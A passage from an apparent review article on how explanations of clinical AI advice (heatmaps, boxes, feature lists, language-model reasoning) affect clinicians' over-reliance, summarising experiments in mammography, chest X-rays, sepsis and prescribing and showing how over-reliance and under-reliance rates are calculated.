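| Method | Question it answers | Data it suits | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How far did each input move this prediction from that of a comparison group? | Tables of named inputs | Hides how inputs combine; shares depend on the comparison group and on how the method treats overlapping inputs |
| LIME | Which inputs matter for patients very similar to this one? | Tables and text; images divided into regions | Shares depend on what counts as similar and may not add up to the prediction |
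| Heatmaps such as Grad-CAM | Which part of the image influenced the output? | Images | Show where but not what; often miss the disease; can change after retraining |
| Counterfactuals | What change would have altered the output? | Tables with few inputs | Many are possible, and some describe impossible patients |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier patients does the model treat as similar? | Images or records, with a store of past cases | Don't show in what respect the cases are similar; may have no role in the calculation |
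| Written reasons from a language model | What argument supports this advice? | Text, such as clinical notes | Can omit what drove the advice, such as a suggestion in the notes |

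## How over-reliance arises and how it is measured

Wrong AI advice harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose the sepsis tool gives a feverish, confused man a 5% risk when he has sepsis. Without the tool, the doctor would probably have given him antibiotics, but after seeing the score, she may decide to wait.

### From wrong advice to a wrong decision

One reason for over-reliance is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first figure one sees. The doctor reads "5%" before she reaches the bedside, so she may put the man's confusion down to age and raise her own estimate only to 10%. Human advisers can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to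 a similar extent in both cases, so part of what researchers call automation bias is probably ordinary deference to advice.

Checking a tool's output also takes effort. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes automation bias as a way of saving that effort by substituting the tool's output for one's own analysis. The effort saved depends on the task. According to Sánchez, a radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis.

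Checking less isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study that used 150 mammography examinations, radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the flags are right, but a cancer in unflagged tissue gets less attention.

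Users may also check a tool less carefully as it keeps being right. If the sepsis score has seemed correct for 50 patients in a row, checking the next one feels like a waste of time. But the doctor may not know how often the tool has been wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could notice the false alarms but had no easy way to count the missed cases.

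At least one experiment provides evidence against the idea that people become less careful with a tool after it has performed well. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes researchers who varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect whether the physicians accepted later ones. However, an experiment may be too short to show the effect, since trust on a ward can build over months.

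#### When the tool gives no warning

Clinicians may treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which Karraz and Shahin call "AI omission trust". They argue that this tendency grows with trust in the tool and is hard to detect afterwards. If a doctor misses a diagnosis because no alert appeared, the incident record shows only the doctor's error.

Their argument is theoretical, but an experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, supports it. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

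Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze also settled on fewer points in these cases, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. This change is small relative to the large loss of sensitivity, so the readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

The readers did not always follow the tool, though. It had also marked 14 cases without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these with its help, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool's highest suspicion score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did with it. Perhaps they found a score of 35 reassuringly low.

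### Workload, time pressure and experience

Anything that makes checking harder should increase over-reliance. Karraz and Shahin argue that a clinician short of time will take a low-risk score as a reason to stop looking. They cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which machine-learning recommendations influenced treatment decisions even when the recommendations were suboptimal, and influenced them more when mental load was heavier.

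AI can add to the workload. In the British study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of the difference may be because cases with many prompts are harder to read.

Experience seems to protect people from over-relying on AI, at least on some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers looking for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the experts may not be immune. But an expert can probably recognise a harmless variant of an artery at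 a glance, and so can check the AI's mark quickly.

### What an explanation could change

An explanation might interrupt this process by exposing an error, such as a mistyped blood pressure behind the feverish man's low score. It might also make wrong advice more convincing. Suppose every reading is correct, but the model has no information about the man's confusion. The display attributes his low risk to his normal blood pressure and lactate. Because both are in fact normal, a clinician may look no further.

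Both effects could occur with the same tool, because an explanation can reveal an error in what it shows but not in what it leaves out. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of both among 23 health professionals. Over-reliance is also common in experiments that don't test explanations.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

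In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the system credibility, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

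| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, inexperienced readers averaged nearly ten wrong ratings each, and very experienced readers averaged six or seven. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, a mistake that could lead to unnecessary tests.

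These figures don't show how many of the wrong ratings the AI caused. The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same mammograms without one. Images in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the interface also included a heatmap that radiologists could switch off, but the experiment didn't compare radiologists with and without it.

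Sánchez adds that errors in 12 of 40 cases far exceed the rate in tools that hospitals use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the bias, though, because frequent errors may have made the radiologists more careful. If so, users of a more accurate tool would follow a larger share of its errors, but they could still make fewer mistakes overall. For example, if a tool is wrong in 30% of cases and users follow half of those errors, they make 15 mistakes per 100 cases. If it is wrong in 2% and they follow four-fifths of the errors, they make fewer than two.

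#### Flawed advice from language models

Training in how language models work does not prevent over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

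Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases with altered advice, first-choice accuracy on those fell by about 29 points, twice the average drop.

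NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and about 70% of participants did so. Physicians who never saw the advice couldn't have followed it, so the effect on those who saw it was probably larger than the averages for all participants.

The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. Wrong advice may have widened the gap by misleading physicians who would otherwise have been right, but the group with flawed advice also missed the help that correct advice gave the others. A third group given no advice would have made it possible to separate these two effects. All the physicians in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

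In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with live suggestions from a diagnostic assistant and some without. The assistant improved their accuracy overall. Their lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

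When the assistant showed the doctors a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the unaided consultations, the software generated suggestions without displaying them, and the doctors still matched the wrong ones 38.8% of the time, so they often made the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (P=.09), so the study suggests over-reliance but doesn't establish it. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

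Clinicians also reject good advice, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have done. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this "algorithmic aversion". It may partly explain the results of a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez describes. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little from access. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

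### Calculating over-reliance and under-reliance

To separate the effect of advice from mistakes the user would have made anyway, researchers can record an answer before showing the advice and another afterwards. The over-reliance rate then follows the narrower definition of over-reliance, which counts only switches away from a correct first answer:

over-reliance rate = cases in which the user switches to the wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

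The under-reliance rate uses only cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right:

under-reliance rate = cases in which the user does not adopt the right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

In an invented example, two groups of doctors each judge 200 cases as sepsis or not sepsis. Their first answers are equally good, and they see the same advice.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Group A's final answer matches the advice | Group B's final answer matches the advice |
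|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 14 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 200 | 154 | 154 |

Group A switches to wrong advice in 14 of 40 cases, an over-reliance rate of 35%. It fails to adopt right advice in 20 of 50 cases, an under-reliance rate of 40%. Group B's rates are 10% and 20%. Both groups start with 65% of answers correct, but group A finishes with 73% and group B with 83%. Group A therefore becomes more accurate overall while following more than a third of the wrong advice it was in a position to reject.

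The rate is also imprecise, because only 40 of the 200 cases count towards it. With 14 switches in 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%.

#### Recording the first answer

Unless clinicians give an answer before seeing the AI's output, researchers can't tell which cases belong in the denominator of the over-reliance rate. A doctor who misses sepsis after seeing a low score may have changed her mind or may never have suspected it.

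Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, asked them about risk and treatment, and then let them reconsider after reading advice from GPT-4.

Karraz and Shahin cite evidence that people over-rely less when they commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. A study that asks them to do so may therefore underestimate over-reliance on a tool that displays its advice immediately.

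Another option is to separate the unaided and AI-assisted readings in time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided and then, at least a month later, with AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The gap makes it harder for readers to remember their first answers, but radiologists sometimes rate the same image differently on another day, so some apparent switches would be due to chance. A second unaided reading would show how many to expect.

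#### Measuring without a first answer

Researchers can instead compare people's accuracy with and without advice on the same set of cases, all with wrong advice. Group A would get 40 of these 60 cases right unaided (67%) and 26 right with the advice (43%). The loss of 14, divided by the original 40, is again 35%. The two results match exactly because nobody in the example switches from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing wrong advice. If some people did, this calculation would understate over-reliance.

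The same calculation for the ten British readers gives a loss of 32 points from 71%. Among the cancers the tool missed, readers using it also missed roughly 45% of those they would have found unaided. This is an approximation because the published figures are medians, and it doesn't show which readers changed their minds.

Knowing when the advice was wrong is even harder in routine care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is fair evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could still have followed a few harmful suggestions without making their notes look different on average.

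#### Agreement rates and trust questionnaires

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the advice. In the invented example, both groups agree with the AI in 154 of 200 cases, or 77%, although group A over-relies three and a half times as often as group B. The rate counts both good advice users rightly accepted and bad advice they should have rejected.

Counting agreement only when the advice is wrong is better but still misleading. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, classed any answer that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. By that measure, group A's rate would be 34 of 60, or 57%, but the doctors had made 20 of those 34 mistakes before they saw the advice. In the Spanish consultations, doctors often matched wrong suggestions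 they had never seen, so the measure can be seriously misleading in practice.

Trust questionnaires usually measure people's opinion of a tool in general, whereas over-reliance concerns what they do when it is wrong. The Spanish doctors rated their assistant highly for usefulness and satisfaction, but they could have done so whether they caught its errors or missed them. Wysocki and colleagues asked health professionals about their trust in a tool that advised whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, but also included two cases in which the tool wrongly recommended discharge, which could reveal over-reliance directly. However, each participant saw one of these cases with an explanation and the other without, so a difference in their decisions might have come from the patients rather than the explanation.

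## Experiments on explanations and clinicians' reliance

A trial of explanations is most informative if some of the AI's advice is wrong and one group of clinicians sees the advice without an explanation. A trial with no such group can rank two explanations but can't show that either is better than none. Several of the best-known trials lack either the wrong advice or this group.

### Heatmaps for a biased model

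In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) were to be the cause. They judged two cases without a model's predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

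*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as older patients' low bone density, so an alert clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model and the change from that baseline.

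| Model | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). That gain was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from heatmaps, but it is strong evidence against using them as a safeguard, because even a gain of 7.2 points would offset less than two-thirds of the loss. It also gives no sign that heatmaps made clinicians more credulous, since accuracy was slightly higher with them for both models.

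The clinicians may have missed the warning because the heatmaps showed only colour over the bones, so they had to guess that the model was responding to age. A sentence stating that the model gives every patient over 80 a high risk of pneumonia would have been much easier to reject. Such a statement is usually called a global explanation, but the trial tested only heatmaps.

A copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah describes another version, which always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more but gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. If the published accuracy figures average all three diagnoses, accuracy for heart failure probably fell by more than 11.3 points.

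### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation. They recruited 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool that the researchers described as comparable to an expert. The advice was wrong for two X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, and right for the other six. Physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject.

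One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. The researchers called this a global explanation, although it didn't describe the whole model.

| | Local (boxes) | "Global" (example image) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
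| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did 7.5 points better with boxes when the advice was right, a statistically significant difference. They did 2.5 points worse with boxes when the advice was wrong, but this difference was not significant. The trial may have been too small to detect an effect on wrong advice, with 429 judgements compared with 1,306 on right advice. Physicians with boxes also did worse on four of the eight X-rays when the advice was wrong and better on the other four, which gives little support to a consistent effect.

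The study found clearer evidence of risk in how quickly physicians agreed with the advice. It combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Physicians who saw boxes scored higher on this measure whether the advice was right or wrong. But they didn't rate the tool as significantly more useful, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the change in their behaviour.

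Boxes helped most with a broken rib and a hiatus hernia. When the advice was correct, accuracy rose from 46% to 64% for the rib and from 80% to 97% for the hernia. A broken rib can be hard to find on an X-ray but easy to recognise once someone points to it. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing clinicians where to look, which a tool could do without explaining its model.

Because no real model produced the advice, radiologists on the research team drew the boxes and chose the example images. The trial tested neat, clinically sensible explanations, not the coarser maps that a method such as Grad-CAM produces. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the tool displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. But the researchers had also made the boxes more precise and the example images more typical at high confidence,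 so the results can't show whether physicians responded to the displayed percentage or to the boxes and images.

#### Weighing the two kinds of error

The results on right and wrong advice can be combined into an expected accuracy:

expected accuracy = (share of advice that is right × accuracy on right advice) + (share that is wrong × accuracy on wrong advice)

If advice is right 75% of the time, as in the trial, the results are:

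- boxes: 0.75 × 92.8% + 0.25 × 23.6% = 75.5%
- example images: 0.75 × 85.3% + 0.25 × 26.1% = 70.5%

Boxes therefore give five more correct diagnoses per 100 cases than the example images do. They prevent about 5.6 errors when the AI's advice is right (75 × 0.075) and add about 0.6 when it is wrong (25 × 0.025), a ratio of nine to one. On these estimates, a hospital should prefer the example images only if an error when the advice is wrong does more than nine times as much harm as an error when it is right.

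Following wrong advice may not do so much more harm than rejecting right advice. A patient with a missed collapsed lung is in the same danger either way. But following wrong advice could do much more harm if the tool's mistakes were concentrated among the sickest patients.

The break-even point also depends on how often the tool is right:

| Advice that is right | Expected accuracy with boxes | Expected accuracy with example images | Cost ratio above which boxes lose |
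|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 3 |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% | 9 |
| 90% | 85.9% | 79.4% | 27 |

The first and last rows assume that physicians would treat a worse or better tool just as they treated this one, which is doubtful.

Even the middle row is uncertain, because the ratio of nine depends on a 2.5-point difference that may not exist. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that boxes could have lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong by as much as 11 points or raised it by as much as 6. If they lowered it by 11 points, the break-even ratio falls to about two, and if they raised it by 6, boxes are better however the hospital weighs the errors.

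Someone who always copied the tool would also have been right 75% of the time. Physicians with boxes did almost exactly as well, because their mistakes when the advice was right cancelled out nearly all they gained by correcting wrong advice. The calculation is also no reason to add boxes to a tool without explanations, because every physician in the trial saw one kind of explanation or the other.

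### When all the advice is right

Another trial compared advice with and without an explanation, but only when the advice was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, with or without a mark showing where the condition was. They also varied whether physicians were told the advice came from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Their analysis covers 222 physicians and six X-rays. They excluded a normal X-ray, which had nothing to mark, and another because of a technical fault.

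The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. The two gains are close enough that radiologists may have benefited too, although the paper's title emphasises the first group. The marks seemed to help both groups considerably on the hardest X-ray.

However, all the advice was correct, so agreeing was always the right response, and a display that persuaded physicians to accept anything would have done best. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same weakness and acknowledges that people may respond differently to incorrect advice. These experiments support using explanations to reduce under-reliance, but they don't show that users would catch a tool's mistakes.

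### Skin lesions and brain scans

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a tool that explains its diagnoses of melanomas and harmless moles in terms dermatologists use. Dermatologists tested the explanations, which were designed to resemble their own reasoning and avoid the ambiguity of heatmaps.

The explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the tool, compared with plain AI advice. The paper's summary reports no matching gain in accuracy. Greater confidence alone could do harm, since a dermatologist who feels sure that a lesion is harmless has less reason to remove it or ask a colleague.

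*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a later, more encouraging experiment, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eye movements. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations. Explanations therefore helped these specialists with a task from their own field. However, the average doesn't show whether they accepted more correct advice or rejected more incorrect advice, which a hospital would want to know.

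The dermatologists also made more fixations, moments when the gaze rests on a point, when they disagreed with the tool. The researchers take this as a sign of greater mental effort. If they are right, disagreeing with the tool takes more effort than agreeing, even with an explanation.

Heatmaps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy in one study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a prediction and a heatmap. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and because the conditions always came in that order, it may partly reflect practice or an extra look at the scans.

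### Choosing a drug or a dose

Treatment decisions are harder to study because there may be several reasonable choices. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, dealt with this by asking five experts in psychiatric drugs to score 24 antidepressants for each imaginary patient as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The researchers then asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose a drug in 17 scenarios, five without a recommendation and 12 with one. Eight of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

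The recommendations came with one of three explanations or none. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, so the researchers could separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. A feature-based explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history, and a rule-based one gave prescribing principles, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

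| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without any advice. It was significantly lower, at 0.262, when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation, and the paper concludes that such explanations lowered accuracy. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the relevant comparison is with wrong advice alone. Accuracy in that condition was 0.298, and the differences between explanation types were not significant. The trial does show that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

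The calculation used for the X-rays gives a different result here. If two in three recommendations are right, the expected score is 0.352 with the feature list and 0.362 with no explanation. The small difference may be due to chance, but it shows that local explanations don't always raise scores on right advice more than they lower them on wrong advice.

The clinicians' scores were low throughout, below the 0.5 given for a fair choice. Many also ignored the recommendations. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with only 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Explanations can hardly change the effect of advice that clinicians don't use. The researchers recruited participants online over two days, partly through social media, so the sample may not be typical of prescribers.

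#### Doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged 16 cases. For each case, the doctor saw either no extra information, what colleagues had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or that dose with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

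The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made little difference. Compared with what doctors prescribed without help, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour with the suggestion alone and 85 ml an hour with an explanation. For the other drug, the average shift was the same with and without an explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the advice alone may already have had as much influence as it could, or that the explanation was too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors said the listed inputs didn't seem physiologically plausible. There was no agreed correct dose, so a doctor who moved towards the AI dose may have improved the treatment or made it worse. The trial therefore measured influence and not over-reliance.

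The doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour in the Johns Hopkins trial, where behaviour changed while ratings stayed much the same.

Some doctors treating sepsis have coped well with poor AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did much worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. The types differed in how much reasoning they left to the physicians.

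Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Following every recommendation would have led them to the best treatment in only 31.8%, so they often recognised or improved on bad ones. A less prescriptive type of advice, which gave physicians material to reason with instead of an answer, led to significantly worse decisions, and they chose the best treatment in 42.9% of them.

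#### Errors the explanation could not show

Wysocki and colleagues tested explanations for a tool that advised on whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The explanations included the inputs that contributed to the tool's advice and a plot of earlier patients, on which users could see some of the tool's mistakes. Adding explanations did not significantly change the health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Participants always saw the cases with explanations second, so practice could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one.

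The tool made the two wrong recommendations in that experiment because it assessed only the severity of COVID-19. One patient needed admission because his kidneys were failing after chemotherapy. A faithful list of inputs could explain why his COVID-19 score was low, but it wouldn't show the user that the tool didn't assess emergencies caused by cancer treatment. A plain statement of the tool's scope would have been more useful here than a better explanation of how it calculated the score.

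### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

A language model can give a doctor a full argument for a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw unedited GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

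| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.

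Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, beating those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped them judge when GPT-4 was wrong. It plausibly helped more with this than the list of five did, but the figures don't support the claim that it helped more than the diagnosis alone, because the reasoning and diagnosis-only groups followed wrong diagnoses almost equally often.

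Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its advice correct in one more case out of 20. Suppose, for illustration, that radiologists are right 90% of the time when the advice is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The improved advice would then raise their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, even if they never read the reasoning.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. When they kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group's accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 89.6% for the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. They note that this second analysis removes the cases where the format mattered most. The results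 suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists accept right advice, but give little evidence that it helped them reject wrong advice.

The researchers suggest that the list of five gave radiologists an illusion of completeness, and that they chose from it without asking whether the answer was missing. This is a warning about a format that looks cautious, since doctors are trained to consider alternatives and a list should encourage them to keep an open mind. However, each format had only a few wrong diagnoses, and they were not always for the same patients, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases.

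Patients and other lay users may be more vulnerable to fluent explanations than doctors. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested several explanation formats for skin diagnoses, including some written by a language model. Lay people showed more automation bias when they saw these explanations, while experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better. A team that has tested its explanations only on clinicians should therefore not assume they are safe in an app for patients.

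### Why the results differ

The type of task accounts for some of the variation. On an X-ray, a box can direct a physician to evidence she can judge for herself, which fits the large gains for the broken rib. A list of the inputs behind a drug dose doesn't provide comparable evidence. The intensive care doctor can confirm that the patient's blood pressure is low, but she probably knew that already, and it doesn't show whether 90 ml more fluid an hour is right.

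Expertise also matters, but its effect isn't consistent across studies. In the Johns Hopkins trial, radiologists saw a bigger difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than other physicians did, probably because they were better at telling the two apart. Experts also have less to gain from a mark on an easy image. But Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed AI-recommended doses, perhaps because senior doctors have no quicker way of checking a dose than junior ones.

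Trials also differ in the quality of their explanations. A box drawn by a radiologist marks what a good explanation should mark. Jabbour and colleagues used a kind of heatmap that is common among developers, and the intensive care doctors saw inputs that some of them found implausible. Results from hand-made explanations show what might be possible when the advice is right, but a team shouldn't expect the same benefit from an automated method until it has tested one. Hand-made explanations may also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong, because a person has made them look sensible.

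The share of wrong advice can reverse the overall result. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 10 points when the advice is wrong. The explanation then raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, but lowers it by 2.5 points if the tool is wrong in half of them. Gaube and colleagues used no wrong advice, the Johns Hopkins researchers made a quarter of it wrong, and Jacobs and colleagues made a third of it wrong. Their overall averages would differ even if clinicians had responded to the explanations in the same way.

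Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians wouldn't form a general view of the tool's accuracy. That makes the experiment better controlled but less realistic, because a doctor on a ward uses the same tool every day. If explanations mostly help people learn a tool's weaknesses over months, an experiment with eight or 12 recommendations would miss the benefit.

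*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that almost every type of explanation has been found to change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The second claim fits most of these trials, but the first is too strong, because AI advice shifted doses in intensive care about as much with the explanation as without it.

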